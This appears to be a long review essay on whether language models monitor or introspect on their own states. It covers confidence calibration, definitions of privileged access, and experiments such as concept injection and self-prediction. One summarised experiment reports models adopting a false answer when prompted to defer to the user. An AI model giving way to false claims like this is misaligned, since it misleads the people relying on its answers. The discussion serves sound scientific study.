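Eight of the 20 models had average deltas of at least 15 points, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest at 39, and GPT-5.4 at 28. Five others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. On six trick questions about a made-up vocabulary, 17 models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet that each was correct.

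Cacioli suggests that the five models that kept nearly all their answers may monitor those answers without using the result. A delta near zero cannot establish that, because a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would get the same score as a model that can but always keeps its answer.

Some of the large deltas are also based on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on the task about comparing quantities and switching rules, but it got 97.7% of the 88 questions right. It gave only two wrong answers and withdrew both. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the same task, so it has no delta there.

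Cacioli describes the rankings by accuracy and by delta as largely inverted, but he reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two, so they are almost unrelated. In support, he cites the model rankings from his other study, which he has since withdrawn. The division of models into types is also sensitive to its thresholds, since moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

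The shortage of errors affects every measure of sensitivity, and it gets worse as models improve. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5 on 108 multiple-choice medical questions, against 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 got six questions wrong and GPT-4.1 mini got four, so each wrong answer accounts for a quarter of the comparisons behind GPT-4.1 mini's score. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, has no AUROC because the measure is undefined for a model that makes no mistakes. Testing strong models therefore requires questions hard enough that they get some wrong.

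### Models compared with people

Steyvers and Peters, citing experiments by Cash and colleagues, report that people and language models doing the same tasks both tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Liu and colleagues report that commercial models have sometimes done better than people, for instance at rating their own predictions of American football games, though such experiments tend to use fewer than 50 items. One group may find the task easier, so equal sensitivity does not show that people and models use their evidence equally well.

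Cash and colleagues also found that people adjusted their confidence after seeing how well they had done, while the models had trouble doing so. Liu and colleagues describe another study in which GPT models largely failed at judgments of learning. Newer models may do better.

Steyvers and Peters note a possible similarity in how confidence arises in people and language models. Koriat proposed that people feel sure of an answer when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Computer scientists separately developed a method of asking a model the same question repeatedly and treating agreement among its answers as confidence. The resemblance is suggestive, but the researcher, rather than the model, usually counts how many of the model's answers agree.

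### Confidence as a learned pattern

Liu and colleagues report that some critics argue language models merely reproduce patterns from their training data. On this view, confidence that predicts correctness is a by-product of imitation and should not count as metacognition.

Human confidence is also largely learned. The memory cues Koriat identified work because they usually accompany correct answers, and feedback improves people's confidence judgments much as training improves those of models. If minds are part of the physical world and work by ordinary causes, there is no reason to expect human confidence to come from anywhere else. If learned signals didn't count as metacognition, most human metacognition wouldn't count either.

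A narrower version of the objection, that confidence may reflect only the type of question, is harder to dismiss. An assistant that hedges about every rare drug would have an AUROC above 0.5 across a mixed set of questions if it made more errors on rare drugs, but its confidence wouldn't indicate which of its answers about those drugs were correct.

To rule that out, a researcher has to compare answers to equally difficult questions. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using models that accept images. In one task, the model had to choose which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers made many images with the same difference in contrast but different random noise and small shifts in position. They measured confidence as the gap between the logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities)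 for the two answers. Among equally difficult images, Qwen 2.5 7B was more often right when the gap was larger, so the gap carried information about the individual answer, at least in this simple setting.

### One signal for both the answer and the confidence

The same experiment supports a different objection. The logit gap that predicts whether the model is right also determines its answer. Similarly, a balance scale tips far when one object is much heavier than the other, and most of its errors happen when it barely tips. The size of the tilt predicts whether the scale is right, but no part of the scale evaluates the weighing. Psychologists call an account of confidence first-order if the same evidence produces both the decision and the confidence, and second-order if a separate process assesses the decision.

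Under first-order accounts, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones as a task gets easier, because an error on an easy image should happen only when the evidence is just past the cut-off. Qwen showed this pattern in all three visual tasks. On harder visual reasoning, the logit gap still predicted correctness but the full pattern disappeared, so these accounts may not apply to everything models do.

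One reply is that the weakest claim never required a second process. Cacioli takes this position in his study of trivia questions, where he counts as monitoring any internal signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. He notes that researchers use similar measures with animals. The position is consistent, but it no longer implies that the model assesses itself in a richer sense.

The other reply is that stated confidence reflects more than the answer's probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. The activations at the line break just after the answer already contained information about the rating the model would later give. Replacing these activations with ones from a question on which the model had been less confident lowered its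 rating, and the reverse swap raised it. The activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

The extra information in stated confidence does not seem to help a model spot its errors. Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). So stated confidence may well contain information beyond token probabilities, but the part that separates right answers from wrong ones could still be first-order. The question remains open for reasoning models, because a single token's probability is a poor measure of their evidence.

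An M-ratio above 1 would be a behavioural sign that confidence drew on something beyond the evidence used to answer. All nine M-ratios in Servajean and Servajean's experiments were below 1. A second process could still inform confidence if the ratings lost more information than it added, but the correlation between confidence and correctness is no reason to assume one. Showing that a model has privileged access, a route to its internal state that an observer lacks, requires separate evidence.

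### Having the capacity and having it to a high standard

Those nine M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. A reader could cite them to argue that language models have metacognitive sensitivity, since all are well above zero, or that their metacognition is deficient, since none reaches 1. Some of the disagreement in the literature is likewise about which standard to apply.

A definition should separate whether a model's confidence predicts correctness from how well it does so. A model has this capacity if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance on new questions of a given kind. How good the capacity is depends on the standard of comparison, such as an ideal observer, a person or the needs of a job.

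If the definition required confidence to predict correctness closely, people would often fail to meet it. Nelson's group found that people's feelings of knowing predict their later performance only weakly, and psychologists took this as evidence that monitoring is imperfect, not absent. The necessary standard also depends on the use. A hospital may need its assistant to flag nearly every wrong dose, while a quiz app can tolerate many unflagged errors.

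But evidence that a model has the capacity is not enough to justify relying on it. Mistral's AUROC of 0.55 on the missing-word task is reliably above chance because it was measured on 10,000 sentences. Someone who checked only the model's low-confidence answers would still miss most of the errors, because it gave nearly all its answers one of two ratings, and the ratings hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

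Poor calibration is a different kind of fault because it is often easy to correct outside the model. If 85% of a model's answers are right when it states 95% confidence, software can display 85% instead. Relabelling can't make model A's ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because model A gives every answer the same rating.

A model's confidence can also predict correctness well in one subject and poorly in another. In Cacioli's trivia study, Gemma-2's confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct on popular culture, but only 8% on science and technology. Anyone who claims that a model "knows what it knows" therefore has to name the kind of question, how the researcher obtained the confidence, and which score they used.

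## What it takes for a model to monitor itself

A model's confidence can predict whether its answers are right even if no part of the model assesses them. The claim that a model monitors itself is stronger, because it concerns how the model's reports about itself come about. An engineer makes this claim about build A, the hospital assistant that hedges because of a pattern in its own activations. It has four premises:

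1. The model has an internal state for the report to describe.
2. The report causally depends on that state.
3. An outside observer could not get the same information from the text.
4. The report comes from a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents something about another internal state of the same model.

Researchers who study these premises mostly use the term "introspection" rather than "monitoring", and they disagree about which premises it requires. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. The description must also derive from a metacognitive representation,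 meaning that the model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it.

### A state to report

A probe can easily detect an internal state that the model itself may be unable to report, as Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They had the language model OLMo 3 read nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence they had altered. The wording stayed the same, so the model could find the answer only in its activations. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. In the released base model, the probe's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.1%, but the model's had risen to 89.6%. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights.

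Rubin and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the model's later success. A simple probe could easily find the location, so a model might learn to report it without gaining any wider access to its own computation. When they added the vector a few layers deeper, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

It is often harder to tell whether a report describes a current state or a stored fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as condos, using random weights for five attributes. The training examples never stated the weights. When the researchers asked the model how much each attribute mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The model may have been monitoring its decisions, or it may have retrieved a description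 of its preferences that was stored during training. In Flavell's terms, retrieval would be metacognitive knowledge without monitoring.

Lindsey mentions a similar case, in which a model's mechanism for judging whether a person or thing was familiar seemed to operate separately from the one that retrieved facts about it. Such a model can answer "do you know who this is?" without retrieving any facts about the person.

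### A report that depends on the state

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. If a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) writes that it is a transformer, the statement is true, but the model may write it only because its developers trained it to.

Other self-reports are inaccurate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

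A researcher can test for dependence by changing the state while leaving the text alone. Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, and asked Claude models whether they noticed an injected thought. The models sometimes detected the injection and correctly identified the concept.

Dependence is still a weak requirement, because nearly everything a model writes depends on its activations. Suppose a model reads a film review and labels it negative. An internal state that represents the review's tone produces the label, and editing that state would change the label. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody takes this to show that the model introspects on its representation of tone. The label describes the review, not the model. This would remain true even if outside readers couldn't predict the label because the model had an odd dislike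 of musicals that they couldn't guess from the review.

### The temperature case

Sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model's text is predictable at low temperatures and erratic at high ones. The model has no direct access to this setting.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature setting was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered that its temperature was low, since the sentence was simple and factual. At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that its temperature was high. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because their definition requires only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the two. Here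 the temperature affects the sentence's style, which in turn affects the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that an accurate report caused by the state it describes need not be introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and the fever helped cause the answer, but they have not introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

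They also tested how well models could report their own sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, in response to prompts for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and neither kind of judgment beat chance.

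These results suggest that the reports rarely meet even Comșa and Shanahan's own requirement of accuracy, though they offered their examples to illustrate a concept and acknowledged that the model often erred. The conceptual dispute would remain even if models could reliably infer their temperature from their own sentences. Song and colleagues argue that moving the sentences into a hidden chain of reasoning would not settle it, because a third party could prompt the model for a similar sentence and judge that.

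### Which outside observer

Song and colleagues define introspection in AI as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They include computation in the definition because a model's answer about itself is valuable if it replaces a computationally intensive analysis of its activations. If another model could get the same answer by reading the transcript, developers might as well ask that model.

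*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on whether models can control their activations, defines strict privileged access by two conditions. A model has such access to a quantity if it can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and if an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. The paper compares this to hunger. A person knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to rely on her expression, her words or a physiological measurement. Sampling temperature fails the test because the model and the observer both have to infer it from the style of the text.

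Aoki and colleagues' definition assumes an observer who can only read the text, whereas Song and colleagues' allows the observer any method that takes no more computation than the model's own, including prompting the model again. In the experiment with nine sentences, the text gives no clue to which one the researchers altered, so a model that identifies it has strict privileged access. But a probe identifies it more reliably and, once trained, takes very little computation. Whether the model still introspects by Song and colleagues' definition depends on whether the computation used to train the probe counts, and whether the labelled examples used in training amount to special knowledge.

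Strict privileged access is more practical for designing an experiment, because a researcher can check it by giving the same text to another model. The comparison with a third party that uses little compute is more useful to a developer deciding whether to rely on self-reports, who usually has more than a transcript to work with.

### A model that predicts its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail this test, because a model can learn its name from training data or a prompt.

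They gave models a prompt and asked about the response they would produce, for example what its second character would be. The models had to answer without writing out the response or any reasoning. The researchers then ran each prompt separately to see what the model did. At first, models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer, so the researchers trained them on examples of their own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same examples and tested both on new tasks:

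| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the results. More training examples did not close the gap. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

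The advantage had limits. Models could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?".

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models have trouble predicting long responses, which are too much to simulate in a single forward pass.

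Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two models differ, for example in their training data, rather than because it introspects. According to Lindsey, they found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, but that there is no extra benefit when a model predicts itself. Van Duijn and colleagues, who review both lines of work, call the evidence for privileged access mixed.

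Even if models do simulate themselves, researchers disagree about what to call it. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives privileged access, but they argue that it isn't second-order, because the model computes "Fuji" as it would for any prompt and then extracts a letter. Lindsey prefers the term "self-modeling", since the predictions are about how the model would behave, not its current state.

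Anyone who can prompt the model can run it on the original prompt and look at the second character, which takes no more work than asking the hypothetical question and is far more reliable. Song and colleagues' definition, read literally, therefore excludes self-simulation, yet they cite this experiment as evidence of privileged self-access.

### Relaying a state and representing it

Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to write "love". The model starts its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The sentence is accurate, it depends on the model's internal state, and the model could not have inferred the answer from earlier text. Lindsey uses this example to show that these three properties are not enough for self-monitoring, because the model had not recognised anything about itself before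 it wrote the word.

His solution is to ask the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an impulse to write "love" does not lead directly to the answer "yes". He argues that a model which answers "yes" after an injection, and "no" otherwise, must first have registered something about the impulse, even if only that it was unusual. He says that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

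Singh and colleagues reply that a much simpler mechanism could pass. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations exceeds a threshold. If injections make activations larger, the rule reliably detects the injections using information that is not in the text. But it does not have to represent the activations as activations. They compare the rule to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little to calling it a reliable link in a causal chain, unless a larger system uses it to stand for the temperature.

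Singh and colleagues find a better analogy for self-monitoring in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by multiplying a dose by a patient's weight. A program with a feature called reflection can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as the fact that a variable named "dose" exists and holds a whole number, and act on those descriptions. Language models always use their activations, and Singh and colleagues want to know whether the models also represent those activations, in the sense of having descriptions of them that they can act on.

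They offer no decisive test but describe evidence that would help:

- **The representation should generalise to fit its supposed content.** If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
- **Other processes should use it as information about the model**, for instance to hedge an answer or change course.
- **It should be separable from the cue that triggers it.** Researchers could inject a vector without making the activations larger, or make them larger without an injection, and see which one the report follows.

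*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this evidence. The researchers altered one of ten positions in a text and asked three models to name the position or answer "none". Small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, affected whether a model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer mainly affected which position it named. Resetting the earlier heads to their undisturbed values suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the position information. Random vectors of the same size did not lead to accurate reports, which counts against the explanation that the models simply report any change above a certain size.

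Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change, the route from the change to the report is internal, and the report does not directly translate the change into words. Their results support the last condition, since a separate step affects whether the model reports what it detected. But a mechanism that only relays a signal can also have two stages, so the results do not establish that the detection heads represent the change as a change in the model's own processing.

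Any such representation may also have little content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models could often detect that a concept had been injected but not identify it, and that one model's wrong guesses were usually "apple". Detection without identification is compatible with Lindsey's criteria, which allow the model to recognise only that a thought is unusual, but it is much less than the ability to explain its own reasoning.

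### Five cases under four standards

The table applies each standard to the hard cases, assuming that the text does not reveal the activations or the program's variables. Some verdicts come from the papers, and others follow from the definitions.

| Case | Lindsey's criteria | Advantage over a cheap third party | Strict privileged access | Privileged access and second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
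| A model labels a review negative | No | No | No | No |
| A rule prints "altered" above a threshold | Disputed | No, if others can read the activations | Yes | No |
| A program describes its own variables | Yes | No, if others can read its memory | Yes | Yes |
| A model infers its temperature from its style | No | No | No | No |
| A model predicts its answer by simulating it | Not shown | Disputed | Yes | No |

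A "yes" for strict privileged access is a weaker verdict than the others, because Aoki and colleagues require it for a fair test but do not claim that it is enough for metacognition. The threshold rule shows why it isn't enough. The program that describes its variables shows a different problem. Under Song and colleagues' definition, a system can stop counting as an introspector merely because someone attaches a debugger. That makes sense if the question is whether the system's reports are useful, but the program itself has not changed.

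### Whether people would pass

Much human metacognition might fail these standards too. Koriat showed that people judge their memories from cues such as familiarity, and Comșa and Shanahan point to accounts in which people discern their own mental states much as they discern other people's. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a view of this kind, in which self-knowledge comes from the same inferences people use to attribute mental states to others. If he is right, requiring language models to have a special inner route to self-knowledge holds them to a standard that people don't meet.

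Lederman and Mahowald compare their results on models to an influential 1977 account of people by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In Lederman and Mahowald's reading of that account, people really can detect that something is unusual, but they make up explanations afterwards.

Researchers who study animals have had a similar argument. J. David Smith, Robert Hampton and others presented behavioural evidence that animals monitor their own uncertainty, and Carruthers reinterpreted it in first-order terms. Suppose a monkey has to say which of two patterns is denser, can skip a trial for a small reward, and skips the hard ones. It may have registered that it was unsure, or it may have learned to skip whenever the patterns look alike, which only requires it to represent the patterns. Singh and colleagues say that progress eventually required neural evidence as well as behavioural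 evidence. They expect the same to hold for language models, where researchers have the advantage that they can observe every internal computation.

They respond to the charge of a double standard by saying that they are testing a particular claim, which is that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations, beyond ordinary processing. They dispute that claim but accept that "introspection" has weaker senses, including the inferential one. They do not attribute the claim to Lindsey, who defines his terms functionally, but they argue that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests it and that passing a functional test does not justify it.

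This answer is sound because a researcher who makes only the weaker claim needs only the weaker evidence. The same rule should apply to claims about people and monkeys. The objection also exaggerates how badly people would do. A student's feeling of knowing a name rests partly on cues that only she has. The feeling is also a judgment about her own memory, and she can use it to decide whether to keep searching.

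Carruthers's account mainly challenges the requirement of privileged access. Someone who infers from her own behaviour that she is angry still has a thought about her own state, even if a friend could have drawn the same conclusion. By contrast, the threshold rule has private information but arguably does not represent any state as its own. A system can therefore have either privileged access or second-order representation without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

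### Whether consciousness belongs in the definition

None of the four standards includes conscious experience. People often treat introspective reports as evidence of it, so a claim that models introspect can sound like a claim that they feel something. Comșa and Shanahan write "internal states" instead of "mental states" to avoid implying consciousness. Their definition covers only the processes that produce a report about a mental state, not how the state feels. They presume that no experience accompanies Gemini's report of its temperature, though they do not rule out conscious AI in general. Lindsey sets aside whether models have subjective experience, and Zou and colleagues make no claim about it.

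Lederman and Mahowald note that under the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory of consciousness, introspective access may be enough for conscious experience. They take no position on whether detecting injected concepts involves the right kind of access. Binder and colleagues speculate that researchers might one day learn something by asking an introspective model whether it is suffering, because its answer would not simply reflect its training data.

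The definition should not require consciousness. Researchers can test all four premises without settling whether a model has experiences. A program that inspects its own variables, for example, can meet the requirement for second-order computation without being assumed to feel anything. Omitting consciousness also keeps Rosenthal's theory open to argument. If "metacognition" meant conscious self-monitoring, researchers would have to establish that a model was conscious before calling it metacognitive, so they could not use its metacognition as evidence of consciousness.

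## Experiments on whether models can report their internal states

In most experiments on self-monitoring, researchers either compute a label from a model's activations and have the model predict it, or change the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Predicting labels leaves the model's processing undisturbed, but the model may be able to infer the label from the text that produced the activations. Changing the activations avoids that problem because the text can stay the same whether or not the researchers intervene, but it puts the model in a state it would not reach in ordinary use.

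### Labels computed from activations

In neurofeedback experiments, a person looks at something frightening, such as pictures of spiders, while researchers record her brain activity and turn it into a score that she can see. She then tries to bring the score down. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this procedure to language models. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who study tool use.) In their reporting task, the model predicts the score instead of changing it:

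1. The model reads a short first-person sentence about right or wrong conduct, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried".
2. The researchers average the model's activations at one layer over the tokens of the sentence. Call the result **h**.
3. They choose a direction **w** in the space of activations and calculate the score **w** · **h**, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.
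4. They turn the score into a label, 0 for low or 1 for high.
5. They show the model many sentences with their labels, then a new sentence, and the model has to give its label.

Nobody tells the model what the labels mean, so it has to work that out from the examples.

The researchers found one direction by training a probe to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. They found others with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions became more accurate as the number of examples grew. It learned the moral direction fastest and predicted it best, and among the principal components it did better on those with more variation. Its accuracy stayed below that of an ideal observer with full use of the activations.

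Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations. That might explain why models describe some of their own computations correctly and others wrongly. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly used a mechanism for sums near 92, but it described different steps when researchers asked how it got the answer.

### Predicting the same labels from the words

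The weakness of this design is that the sentence determines the activations. A model that noticed the sentences labelled 1 described bad behaviour could predict the moral direction from the text alone.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first shuffled the moral and immoral labels among the sentences and retrained the probe. The new probe still defined a direction and gave every sentence a score along it, but sentences with the same label no longer shared a meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from well above chance to about what it would get by always giving the more common label. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen 2.5 model.

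This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier claim that models can report only some directions, and that they do so more easily when the directions are meaningful. The other test is a stronger challenge. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent each word before the network has processed it in context. With the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the model did. Success at the task therefore does not require privileged access. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a version of the task with labels that nobody could predict from the text could still require it.

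### Two answers to one question

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) chose labels that seem harder to guess. They gave models questions along with a false claim, such as that Encyclopedia Britannica lists New York as the capital of France. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers call a model's internal representations of Paris and New York "beliefs", meaning only that they guide what the model does.

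To measure how strongly a belief is present, they copy the activations at one token and one layer into a separate run of the model, where they replace the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentions Paris, those activations score 1 for Paris, and otherwise they score 0. The dominance of a belief *b* is the average score over the *T* tokens of the reasoning and the *L* layers:

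BD(*b*) = (1 / *TL*) × Σ ψ(*t*, *l*, *b*)

Here ψ is the score of 0 or 1 at token *t* and layer *l*.

These beliefs respond to the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim and −0.35 when it did. In Llama 3.3 70B, the difference fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Beliefs also affect the answer. When the researchers strengthened the belief the model had not acted on, its preference moved towards the corresponding answer in 67% to 85% of cases. The models therefore have an internal state that they could report.

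For the reporting task, the researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high. They showed each model 30 labelled examples, described as "brain activation" scores, and had it label 810 others. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 54%, compared with 33% for random guessing, which is a weak baseline because the three labels were not equally common. The researchers also report macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.46, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for always giving the most common label, so they had learned a little about the labels. However, a score of 0.24 implies that one label covered about 56% of the items in the most uneven set, so always giving that label would have been right more often than either model was.

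Even that modest success may not need privileged access. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "New York". The classifiers scored between 48% and 57% and matched or beat the models in every comparison. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are. The comparison was uneven, since the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. The results show that the names contain enough information to explain the models' scores, but the models may have used something else.

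Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two further results that are harder to explain by the names alone. First, on questions where the two models' dominance scores differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. Second, injecting a representation of the false answer into Gemma, with the text unchanged, raised the share of "high" predictions for that answer from 17% to 47%. Injecting an unrelated belief made little difference.

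Singh and colleagues reply that if a model works out its prediction from the names, changing its representation of a name will also change the prediction. The injection result therefore shows that the report depends on an internal state, but a model's verdict on a film review also depends on one. The advantage at self-prediction is better evidence of privileged access, but it could come from differences between the models, such as which names each saw most often in training. The same objection applies to Binder and colleagues' experiments on self-prediction.

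Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also looked for signs that a model detects conflict between its beliefs. Their conflict score at each token is

*c* = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the dominance of the two beliefs at that token. It is high only when both are strong and nearly equal. When the prompt told Llama to treat the user as the authority, it adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When the prompt told it to trust its own knowledge, the figures were 11% and 7%. Instructions thus had more effect when conflict was high, and the researchers suggest that the model may be tracking the conflict. A simpler explanation is that an instruction can easily tip the balance between two equally strong answers, even if nothing in the model registers that they conflict. The researchers themselves say that only a study of the mechanism could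 confirm a second-order process.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's concept injection changes a model's internal state without changing the prompt, so the model can't learn of the change by reading the prompt. To make a vector for "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He used the same prompt on every trial, but on injection trials he added the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the model's reply.

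A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written an out-of-place word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one failure, the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, it denied the injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

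Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and most of the follow-up studies used smaller open models, so these rates don't show what the newest models can do.

Lindsey tested several less interesting explanations:

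- Injections might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. But they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".
- The model might claim to detect a thought because that gives it an excuse to mention the concept. But when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of trials.
- Any disturbance might produce the same report. But random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

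Other models do not always pass such checks. Victor Godet found that injection in Mistral-22B raised the probability of "yes" by a similar amount when the model was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. He later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task that did not use yes-or-no answers.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, without telling it about injection. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations that came before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the model's judgment of what it had meant depended partly on its earlier activations.

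Concept injection meets two conditions for self-monitoring that the labelling experiments left in doubt. The model's report depends on its internal state, and someone who reads only the prompt cannot tell whether a concept was injected. It is less clear whether the model represents the state as its own. Other details in a successful reply may also be invented. For example, the experiment cannot check the model's claim that a thought feels "overly intense".

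### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

A model may name an injected concept only because the vector makes that word more likely, as in Lindsey's example of the word "love", so naming the concept is not enough to show that the model detected the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald separated detecting an injected concept from naming it in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections but named the concept in only 1% to 14% of trials. Llama detected between 4% and 32% and named between 1% and 13%. These figures exclude incoherent replies. Neither model gave a false alarm, though the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas they should at least be related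 to the injected concept if detection drew on its content.

Three further experiments also suggest that the models detect early that something is unusual and settle on a name later, with help from the continuing injection. Inserting the concept word into the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names came as late as the 43rd word on average.

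The same study found that a bias toward answering "yes" can look like detection. The researchers asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, which it had no information about. At many layers, it said "yes" about as often as when they asked about itself. At one layer where it did better on questions about itself, an injection still led it to report feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At the layers where it did better, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so some of the effect remains after subtracting the bias.

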